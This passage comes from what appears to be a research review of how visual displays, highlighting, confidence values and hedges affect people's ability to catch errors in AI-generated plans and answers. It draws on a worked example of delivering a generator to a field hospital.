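| Errors | One planted mistake, in a labelled step | The agent's own mistakes |
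| What a reader needs for checking | All on the screen | Often only in screenshots or on the web |
| Compared with | Plain text, same set of problems | Other summaries, different tasks |

Chance explains some of the disagreement, because the web studies are too small to contradict the mathematics experiment. In the third web study, people caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points worse to 28 better. The 12-point benefit that Zhou and colleagues found is well within that range. The flowchart's poor score in the second study could be due to the tasks used. Chance is a less likely explanation for the mathematics result, which comes from ten times as many people, although that experiment tested several features together.

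What participants said best fits the explanation that the content of the nodes matters. In the mathematics graph, the wrong value is written on a node, next to the values it came from. In the flowchart, the node describes what the agent was doing, and the error is either in a screenshot one click away or not displayed at all. Node content would also explain why the editable reasoning graph succeeded even though its arrows add nothing, since its nodes contain the full text of each step.

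If this explanation is right, a node in the generator plan should include what the agent took from the bridge report, such as "North Bridge carries 12 tonnes, inspected 3 March", rather than only "checked the bridge report". An official who knows that the road crosses the South Bridge would then see the error without opening anything. No published experiment seems to have varied only this. A simple one would show people the same agent runs as two flowcharts that differ only in whether the nodes include the facts the agent used.

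Graphs should help most with errors of reasoning and omission, and least with false facts from sources, which are the main risk in the generator plan. An attentive reader can catch an arithmetic mistake from the display alone because it contradicts something else on the screen, but a price taken from an out-of-date page contradicts nothing there. To catch a false fact like that, the user needs a link to the source or some outside knowledge. The experiments are consistent with this difference but don't establish it, because Zhou and colleagues had too few verdicts per error type and the web studies didn't vary the type of error systematically.

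The meaning of the arrows could also matter. A reader who doubts a value in a dependency graph can follow the arrows back to its origin, whereas arrows that show only sequence lead back to whatever the agent did just before. But there is little sign that people in these experiments needed arrows, since the stepped text in the mathematics experiment had none and achieved most of the improvement.

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, came to a similar view while designing displays for long reasoning traces. They tested three prototypes with four experts: a diagram of nodes and links, a set of nested boxes, and a timeline. One expert valued the arrows, but the others preferred the boxes and the timeline, and in dense traces the crossing lines gave no advantage over reading from left to right or from top to bottom, so they dropped the diagram. In the main study, 18 people understood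 the model's reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort with either of the remaining displays than with the raw text. Grouping and summarising the steps was enough for this benefit. But the study tested whether people could follow the reasoning, and the flowchart users show that a person can follow a process well and still accept a wrong result.

The effect of length is harder to isolate, since all the long tasks here also had different displays and errors. But length can't be the whole explanation. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) used ten portions of real sessions with a coding agent and showed people either the agent's own log or a visual display of the trace. People answered 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the display and 76% with the log. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People who are asked where an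 error is already know there is one, so the test leaves out the hardest part of the web agent tasks, which was suspecting that anything was wrong. The result does suggest that a good display of a long trace helps people who know what they are looking for.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for reasoning traces that can run to a hundred steps or more. The display draws lines from each step to the steps that depend on it and marks suspected errors in red. Its error detector caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong, so users had to check the marks themselves. Sixteen people tried the display on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. No comparison group read the traces as plain text, so the rating can't show that people located more errors with the display than they would have by reading.

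Their main complaint was that the lines pile up when one step supports many later ones. One participant said that with many lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The stock list in the generator plan would be such a step if the plan had forty deliveries from the same supplier. It would have the most arrows of any node, and they would be the hardest to follow, although the stock list is the one source the plan can't do without.

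## Highlighting the relevant parts and hiding the rest

Most questions about a plan concern only a few of its nodes. A display can highlight those nodes and fade or hide the others, which makes these questions quicker to answer and clears away many crossing lines. But people may stop looking at the rest of the plan. In several experiments, people who saw highlights were faster but missed more errors.

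### Tracing arrows and matching text

A program finds the relevant nodes in a dependency graph by following the arrows. It follows them backwards from a step to find what the step needs, and forwards from a source to find what the source affects.

If a user asks what the bridge report affects in the generator plan, the display highlights the report, the road delivery and the goal, and fades the stock list, the road map, the timetable, the purchase and the ferry delivery. If the user asks what the road delivery needs, the program traces the dependencies backwards and highlights the purchase, the stock list, the road map and the bridge report.

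Users can easily misread the answer about the bridge report. The goal is highlighted because one of its routes uses the report, but the generator can still arrive by ferry. The ferry delivery is faded, although a user who has just heard that the bridge is closed most needs to see it. A display could avoid both problems by using one colour for steps that lose all their support and another for steps that still have an alternative, and by keeping the alternative visible.

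Tracing is also least useful for the most important sources. For example, if the user asks what the stock list affects, the display highlights everything except the other three sources.

When reliable dependency arrows aren't available, a program can find relevant passages by matching text. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used BM25, a standard search formula that scores a paragraph by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. The query combined an AI's answer with the name of the field that the answer filled in, and the display showed the three highest-scoring paragraphs of the source.

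A language model can also do the matching while it writes. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to copy out the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then write its solution with the same tags around the phrases that use those facts. A script then highlights text with matching tags in the same colour. The prompt includes eight examples, which show the model that a fact is key if the question couldn't be answered without it.

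Both methods can miss what a step depends on. A search for "the bridge can carry the truck" may skip a notice that "the crossing is shut to heavy vehicles" because the two share almost no words. A model that overlooks a fact while solving a problem probably won't tag it either.

### Which step to check first

A user with limited time also needs to know where to start. Conklin and North propose ranking each node *v* by

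*S*(*v*) = *U*(*v*) × *D*(*v*),

where *U* measures how uncertain the node is and *D* measures the consequences for the conclusions that depend on it. They leave the weights in *D* open. For the generator plan, one reasonable choice is to let *U* be one minus the confidence value, and *D* the difference in the plan's chance of success between the source being right and being wrong. If the road and the ferry fail independently, apart from sharing the stock list, three of the sources score as follows:

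| Source | *U* | *D* | *S* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferry timetable | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.087 |
| Bridge report | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.068 |
| Stock list | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.045 |

The bridge report would rank first by uncertainty alone, and the stock list by consequence alone. Multiplying the two puts the timetable first, since it is fairly doubtful and supports the better route. With these definitions, *S* is also the amount by which the plan's chance of success would rise if the user checked the source and found it correct. Confirming the timetable would raise that chance from 0.863 to 0.95.

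Conklin and North call the formula a design hypothesis. They plan to compare it with rankings by uncertainty alone and by consequence alone, but have no results yet. They also want contradictions and assumptions marked by the user to stay visible whatever their score.

A single missing arrow can reverse the order. If the graph lacks the arrow from the timetable to the ferry delivery, the program treats the ferry as running whenever there is a generator to carry. *D* falls to zero for the timetable, and also for the bridge report, because the plan seems to have a backup that never fails. The stock list moves to the top with a score of 0.05, so the user starts with the most reliable source in the plan. Such gaps are likely in graphs that a language model extracts from text, since the best extractor Lee and colleagues tested missed roughly a third of the arrows.

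An inflated confidence value causes a similar problem, because a source with a value of 1 scores zero no matter how much depends on it. The formula also leaves out the time and effort of checking. If calling the ferry company takes two minutes and inspecting the bridge takes half a day, the user should call first, even if the bridge has a somewhat higher score.

### Mazes with a highlighted route

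The best evidence that highlighting can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the temptation to accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task.

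Each maze had four exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

In an experiment with 340 people, the highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). The estimated difference there was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. This is probably on a log-odds scale, which would mean the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the route.

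Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the route made no difference in the smallest mazes, but the interval there is −1.68 to 2.17, wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the largest mazes. For the middle size, the interval is −0.31 to 2.08. The experiment is much stronger evidence that highlighting helps with hard mazes than that it doesn't help with easier ones.

Another 170 people saw the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted route in both the medium and the large mazes, and did no better than people who saw only the suggestion. The directions described the same route, but participants had to trace it square by square to find the wall. (The researchers recruited this group later and compared it with the earlier participants, so the assignment wasn't random.)

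In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake even easier to see. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Each judged only about three wrong suggestions, so a true acceptance rate of 6% could still have produced no cases about one time in twenty. More importantly, the program could change the colour only because it had the location of the AI's mistake. A plan display could do the same for errors that a program can detect, such as a truck heavier than the limit in the bridge report, but not for a report that has gone out of date without anyone noticing.

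In a further experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. People who approve plans for someone else and have nothing to lose themselves may check less carefully than these results suggest.

The main difficulty in applying the result to plans is that a maze contains all the evidence needed to check a route. Anyone who traces a wrong highlighted route will reach a wall, but the highlighted path from the bridge report to the hospital looks the same whether the bridge is open or closed. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many AI systems highlight only the words or parts of an image behind a prediction, and that their findings may not apply to such highlights.

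### Highlighted facts and short excerpts

Nguyen and colleagues tested highlights of that more common kind. They took 120 language model solutions to arithmetic and reading problems, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without the colours. Each of 63 students judged ten solutions, either all with colours or all without, and had up to two minutes per solution. The wording was identical, so any difference beyond chance should come from the highlighting.

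| | With highlights | Without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were a quarter faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. They also accepted more of the right answers, but the evidence for that is weaker. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across students and the groups were about equal in size, the increase in accepted wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, and the increase in accepted right answers is less than one.

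Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy on real datasets. By their figures, highlights raise it when more than about 75% of the answers are right. But highlights could also let more errors through. On 17 benchmarks, two models answered 87.2% of questions correctly with the tagging prompt and 85.4% with the ordinary one. If people caught errors at the rates in the user test, they would miss about six wrong answers per hundred questions with highlights and about four without.

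The colours probably mislead people because they show that the solution used the facts in the question, but not whether it used them correctly. A solution that adds two numbers when it should multiply them can still have every fact highlighted correctly. In the generator plan, a coloured link between "the bridge carries 12 tonnes" and the same figure in the report would reassure the reader, even if the loaded truck weighs 14 tonnes.

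Linking to evidence outside the answer works better, provided people read the evidence itself and not an AI's account of it. Irons and colleagues asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three best-matching paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer.

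| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per correct verdict | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Verdicts that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last row can be calculated from the two above it and the share of wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, so it doesn't show how badly the third group did at finding errors. People who read the explanations also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

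For complicated answers, such as lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with an explanation, and possibly more accurate than those with the excerpted paragraphs (p = 0.08). Irons and colleagues suggest that an excerpt can leave out something the reader needs. For example, three paragraphs of a bridge report might be enough to check the weight limit, but not to check whether the road is safe, because a warning could be anywhere in the report.

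*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People will also read evidence when it is close at hand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. However, participants in an experiment may be more diligent than someone who has already approved many plans that day.

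### What people miss outside the highlights

Highlighting can also make people worse at finding problems in the parts that aren't highlighted. Psychologists have studied this mostly with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. In a typical experiment, people without medical training learn to recognise a few cancers and then search mammograms for them, with red boxes around the areas the software supposedly flagged.

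The boxes help when they are right, but when a box is in the wrong place, or missing from an image with a cancer, people miss more cancers than they would without the software. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, call this over-reliance and describe how a bright mark captures attention automatically. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses another possible cause, that people stop searching too soon after a misleading cue.

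Eye-catching marks can't fully explain this over-reliance. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced the box with a text message beside the image, such as "Cancer Present". Across four experiments with 152 people, participants still relied too much on the software when it was wrong. A plan display that lists "steps to check" in a side panel could therefore have the same problem as one that colours them in the graph.

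*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024) tested a situation closer to an unexpected fault in a plan. Participants in a military video game clicked on threats, and the game marked the common threats but never the rare ones. The first experiment found no clear harm from the marks. In the second, each person encountered only one rare threat, and those who had seen the common threats marked were more likely to miss it. A third experiment, in virtual reality, found similar results for informative marks.

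These effects may not be the same size for plans, because reading a plan is different from searching an image for a few seconds, but the situation is similar. If a display highlights the bridge report when the problem is that the supplier sold its last generator yesterday, the highlight gives the user a reason to look at the report instead of the supplier.

Delaying the marks seems to help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people viewed 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which showed a cancer. They missed fewer cancers when they searched each image unaided before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. A plan display could keep its highlights off until the user has read the plan once.

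Users might be less careful on the first reading if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image the first time when they expected the software to mark it afterwards. If the highlights are optional, people may not use them. Kunar's participants called up the boxes on only 34% of images when they had the choice.

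Warnings are less dependable. In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, a mild warning that the software could cause missed cancers had no effect. A stronger warning, which told people to ignore the boxes, reduced the cancers they missed when a box was in the wrong place, but only when half the images contained a growth. When one image in ten contained a growth, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Serious faults in a good planner's output should also be rare, so a line of text saying that the highlights may be incomplete would probably do little.

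Another option is to mark every place that needs checking. *Errors in visual search* (2025) examines how marks around all the items in an image reduce misses, since they can draw the eye to places people would otherwise skip. A plan could similarly have a checkbox beside every step. This is practical for the generator plan, but in a plan with hundreds of steps, people would again have too much to check, which is the problem highlighting was supposed to solve.

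### Plans too large for one screen

Large graphs are already common. Conklin and North note that the 1,260 reasoning traces that Lee and colleagues collected contain about 247,700 steps, an average of nearly 200 each. To make a graph that large readable, a display can collapse several nodes into one, filter out nodes that don't meet some condition, or replace a group of steps with a written summary, though each method can hide different information.

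Conklin and North propose a rule for collapsing the graph. The program assigns each node to a group and draws an arrow between two groups whenever an arrow in the full graph crosses from one to the other. It keeps the type and number of the original arrows, and the user can expand a group to see its members. This preserves every dependency between groups but can also suggest dependencies that don't exist.

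Suppose the generator plan also includes buying fuel for an ambulance from a second supplier, and the display collapses the generator and fuel purchases into one node called "Purchases". An arrow runs from the fuel supplier's price list to this node, and another runs from the node to the ferry delivery. A reader who follows these arrows will wrongly conclude that delivering the generator depends on the fuel supplier. To prevent this, the program should trace dependencies on the full graph before collapsing it, then add a label to the group such as "1 of 2 steps affected".

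Collapsing nodes can also hide alternatives. If the road and ferry deliveries become a single "Delivery" node, the bridge report and the timetable both point to it, and the reader can't tell whether the plan needs both or only one.

Filtering removes nodes, so the user can't notice them even by accident. A filter that shows only sources with confidence values below 0.7 would keep the bridge report but remove the stock list, which both routes need. Fekete and colleagues describe a related problem in data analysis, where most displays treat their data as a single table. When that table combines several others, hiding the links between them can introduce subtle errors.

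Summaries can hide disagreements. If one step lists the bridge as open and a later one lists it as having closed on Monday, a language model might summarise both as "checked the condition of the bridge". Conklin and North want summaries to keep links to the original steps, show how many steps they replace, and list any unresolved disagreements. They plan to measure how faithful the summaries are as well as how quickly people navigate.

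No published experiment seems to have tested whether collapsing, filtering or summarising a plan with dozens or hundreds of steps helps people judge it. Conklin and North plan to vary the length and density of reasoning histories, but have not reported results. The largest structure in the highlighting experiments is a 50-by-50 maze. Highlighting helped there, but the whole maze stayed on the screen, and every wrong route crossed a visible wall.

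## Showing confidence values and what users do with them

Highlighting shows users where to look in a plan, and a confidence value shows how much doubt there is. An interface can show it as one score, a number on each node of a graph, shading on single words, or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". In experiments, these displays changed people's behaviour more reliably than they improved the answers people gave. The largest improvement came from a display whose warnings were nearly always right and whose users could fix the error with one more search.

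### Four ways to show the same doubt

Each form leaves out something that a user of the generator plan might need.

| Form | What the user sees | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score | 0.86 beside the whole plan | Which source is doubtful |
| Value on each node | 0.6 on the bridge report, 0.95 on the stock list | The chance that the whole plan works |
| Word shading | Red behind "12" in "carries 12 tonnes" | Whether the fact or only the wording is uncertain |
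| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but the bridge should carry the truck" | How large the doubt is |

People also disagree about what a confidence value means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about percentages shown beside an answer. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

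In a separate experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with one of five indicators of confidence or sources, or with none. The indicators slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This is evidence about first impressions, but it doesn't show whether any indicator helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

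### Medical questions with three uncertainty displays

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three of the four forms with plain text. They randomly assigned 192 people, none with a medical job, to four equal groups. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Before answering, participants read an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time, and could open its links or search the web.

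The text came from gpt-4o-mini and was the same for everyone. The displays showed uncertainty, so 87% uncertainty corresponds to a confidence value of 0.13.

- One score: the model stated its uncertainty about the whole answer, and the display showed it as a red bar with a percentage.
- Graph: the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and stated its uncertainty about each. A program adjusted these values, and the display put them on linked nodes.
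- Word shading: the program computed each word's uncertainty from the model's probabilities and used darker red for less probable words. Users could hide the shading below a threshold of their choice.

| | No values | One score | Graph | Word shading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
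| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Because the AI gave equal numbers of each, the gains on right answers cancelled out the losses on wrong ones. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same agreement rates would give 79% accuracy with shading and 76% without.

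Shading may reassure people because a fluent wrong answer can be almost entirely white, and a reader might take the lack of red as a sign that the answer is correct. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The single score and the graph both made people less confident in their own answers. The graph also made them check less. With the graph, they clicked a link in 32% of trials and searched the web in 25%, compared with 56% and 34% without values.

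### Why a clear structure can replace outside checking

With a graph of arguments, the reader can look at each argument, compare the points for and against, and see the uncertainty the model assigned to each. This feels like checking, but the arguments and uncertainty ratings come from the same model that wrote the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the display for a kind of internal verification in place of outside sources. One participant in the graph group didn't check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

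Even a counterargument can add to the false reassurance. One question was whether Benadryl contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, a steroid nasal spray. The right answer is yes, but the model answered no. It then objected that the two drugs are hard to compare, and used this to support its wrong answer. A reader could think that the model had considered both sides.

Time may also play a part. The groups took about the same amount of time, so people with the graph may have spent time reading it that others spent on links and searches.

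In the generator plan, the node for the bridge report might show one argument that the bridge is safe (engineers rebuilt it in 2019) and one against (it rained heavily last week). An official could weigh these, decide the bridge is probably fine, and never phone the ministry. If the node also showed when someone last confirmed the report and a number to call, the official might be more likely to phone, although the study didn't test this.

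The missing checks did little measurable harm in this experiment, since accuracy was 65% with the graph and 66% without values. One reason is that checking didn't work very well, partly because some of the links were broken or irrelevant. People without values still accepted half of the wrong answers. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. A phone call about the bridge would be much more informative, so skipping it could do more harm.

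People with the graph also seem to have chosen sensibly when to check the AI. They clicked links and searched roughly half as often when it was right as when it was wrong. The plain-text group showed no significant difference between the two cases.

### What the medical experiment leaves open

The experiment used questions with two possible answers, but a plan has many parts that can fail separately. It also used gpt-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Newer models would probably make different mistakes and give different confidence values.

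Each display also used its own method of estimating uncertainty. If word shading had worked better than the single score, the cause could have been the shading, the finer detail, or the use of word probabilities instead of stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice as realistic because developers use different methods for different levels of detail. But the experiment still compares three complete designs and can't isolate the effect of detail. It also didn't include a graph without values, so we can't tell whether the arguments or the numbers reduced checking.

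The statistical evidence is moderate. With ten measures for each trial and three displays to compare with plain text, one or two of the thirty comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. The result for word shading rests on a single measure that barely did so. The result for the graph is sturdier because link clicks, web searches and people's own reports of relying on the AI all point the same way. (The study also asked how confident people were in the AI, but one analysis puts this lowest with the graph and another puts it highest, so those ratings are no help.)

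Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident values may explain why accuracy didn't rise. That is plausible for language models generally, but it doesn't fit the single scores in this study. The model gave uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for its four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of its four right ones. Someone who took the opposite answer whenever uncertainty was above 50% would have got five of these seven right, and a threshold of 40%, chosen with hindsight, would have given six.

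The scores contained useful information, but people mostly didn't use it. They may not have realised how strong it was. When a model answers "no" to a yes-or-no question with 87% uncertainty, the number means that "yes" is much more likely, but a person could easily read it as a sign that the question is hard. Several participants complained that they didn't know how the system had arrived at its values.

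### Highlighting what a programmer would change

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two kinds of highlighting on code. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each completed three short Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. Every task started from model-written code that contained errors. One task had no highlights. In another, the display highlighted the words and symbols to which the model had given the lowest probability. In the third, it highlighted those that programmers were most likely to change.

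To find the likely changes, the researchers first had nine other programmers fix the same code, six for each task, and highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same number of characters in total.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
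| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely changes highlighted than with low probabilities highlighted. Compared with no highlights, highlighting the likely changes significantly reduced the number of characters they added, but the reduction in time was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

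Low probability was a poor guide to errors because it often reflects a choice between acceptable wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The display highlighted ordinary words such as "class" and "return", but in one task it did not highlight keywords that don't exist in Python.

People mostly ignored the highlights on low-probability words, keeping 74% of these words when they were highlighted and 77% when they weren't. For the likely changes, highlighting reduced the share people kept from 54% to 35%. So highlighting influenced people mainly when they could see a reason to change the marked word.

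The main limitation is that the better highlights came from people who had already fixed the same code, which made them close to an answer key. The study shows how much good highlights could help, but a real system would have to predict changes to code that nobody has fixed yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose learning from large records of programmers' edits. A planning system could similarly learn from officials' changes to past plans, though that would work better for routine deliveries than for a one-off delivery to a field hospital.

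Even these highlights left one error unmarked. In one task, deleting a single highlighted "0" made the code pass every test but left it wrong in a rare case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with that highlight made this mistake, about as many as in the other groups, but they submitted sooner.

Most of the programmers disliked a single score for the whole piece of code. One said that 90% and 80% didn't feel very different. Another pointed out that anything below 100% would still need debugging.

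Later evidence on word probabilities agrees with the code study, since the shading in the medical experiment used them and didn't improve accuracy either.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge takes up no extra space on the screen and requires no explanation of percentages. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge with 404 people and eight medical questions. Villavicencio and colleagues later adapted the experiment's design. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A fourth group answered the questions without any AI.

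| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Correct final answers | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" improved accuracy significantly and impersonal ones such as "it's not clear" did not, but the two kinds didn't differ significantly from each other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that first-person hedges can help, but only weak evidence that they work better than impersonal ones.

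The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges could help only by making people more careful. This improved accuracy because half of the answers were wrong and people did quite well on their own. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. By these figures, random hedges would start to reduce people's overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

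The wording also affected how people explained the hedges. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. A few people suspected that the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. In a plan, "the ministry's two reports disagree about the bridge" would be more useful than either kind of hedge, because it gives the reason for the doubt.

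First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the human ratings developers use for training were similarly biased against text that expresses uncertainty. The models tested rarely hedged unless prompted to, and when they stated their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

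More recent work suggests the problem has persisted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models prioritized decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also cites Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. An official planning an emergency field hospital might therefore get fewer warnings than someone planning an ordinary delivery.

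### Coloured figures in search answers

The clearest success for confidence values comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3 to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. Another saw figures highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red highlighting.

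The tool was usually right on the first two pairs, and all three groups did well. On the third pair, it often gave a cargo space that was much too small, and only 26% of people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

The colours worked by prompting people to search again, mostly when the answer needed it. Among those whose first query for the third pair asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 people with colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. For the second pair, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 people with colours did so.

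Two features of the study design made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had loaded the correct measurements into the tool for every query except the first one about the third pair, so red usually marked a real error and a second query would give the right figure. Word probability also works better for a measurement than for a sentence, because a measurement can be written in fewer acceptable ways. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

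Warren and colleagues report that later studies of highlighting have had mixed results. In a study by Do and colleagues, colouring passages by how factual they were made answers easier to validate and raised trust. In another experiment, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

### When a value can improve a decision

A confidence value can improve a decision if it distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, adds to what the user already knows, and gives the user something they can act on. Even a well-calibrated value may not distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

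Even a value that separates sources well may leave the decision unchanged. Suppose that relying on a wrong source would cost the hospital *L* hours of power, and that checking a source takes *c* hours and always reveals the truth. For a source with a confidence value of *p*, a check is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If *L* is 100 hours for every source in the generator plan (a simplification, since the plan has a backup route), the official should check:

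| Time per check | Check sources with a value below | Sources to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0.99 | All four |
| 15 hours | 0.85 | Bridge report and ferry timetable |
| 50 hours | 0.50 | None |

The middle row is the only one where the values determine which sources to check. When checks are quick, the official should do them all and can use the values only to choose the order. This is one reason a programmer who has to debug the code anyway has little use for the difference between 80% and 90%.

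Whether a confidence value helps depends on the user, as with the driver who had already crossed the bridge that morning. Users as a whole may also have become more sceptical, and a general reminder to be careful adds less when people are already careful. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, run in 2023, people shown answers without hedges accepted 67% of the wrong ones. In Villavicencio and colleagues' later experiment, people shown answers without confidence values accepted 52%. The comparison is rough because the participants and the AI's answers were different.

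Random hedges improved accuracy on medical questions, while scores that largely separated right answers from wrong ones did not. One possible reason is that users could act more effectively on the hedges than on the scores. In the hedging experiment, people who searched for themselves got 74% of the answers right, so anything that steered users away from the AI was useful. In the later experiment, people had links and a search panel, but their checks often failed to reveal the error. *U-Lens* (2026), a system for long AI answers, aims to help users locate uncertainty, evaluate it and act on it.

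Users can act on a confidence value without checking it. If nobody can reach the bridge before the truck leaves, the official can still change the order of the routes. Once the team has the generator, the road has a 54% chance of working and the ferry has an 80% chance. The plan tries the road first, but if turning back would take most of a day, the difference is a good reason to start with the ferry.

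## Asking what-if questions and editing the plan before it runs

A display with refutation lets an official who doubts the bridge report remove it and see what fails, instead of only reading its confidence value. Other tools answer questions about plans the system didn't choose, check a plan against the user's own rules, or let the user rewrite it. People tend to like these tools, but in the largest experiment on editing, participants made good plans slightly worse on average and trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones.

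### Removing one source at a time

As the supporting sets showed, the generator plan survives without the bridge report, because the ferry delivery never used it, but not without the stock list. Recalculating the chance of success after each removal also shows how much weaker the plan becomes:

| Removed | Steps that fail | Chance of success | Sources the plan now can't do without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
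| Nothing | None | 0.86 | Stock list |
| Bridge report | Road delivery | 0.76 | Stock list, timetable |
| Timetable | Ferry delivery | 0.51 | Stock list, road map, bridge report |
| Stock list | Purchase and both deliveries | 0 | The plan has already failed |

(These totals assume that the road and the ferry fail independently, apart from sharing the stock list.)

The last column shows why one refutation isn't enough. An official who removes the bridge report, sees that the plan still works and stops there may not notice that the ferry is now the only route.

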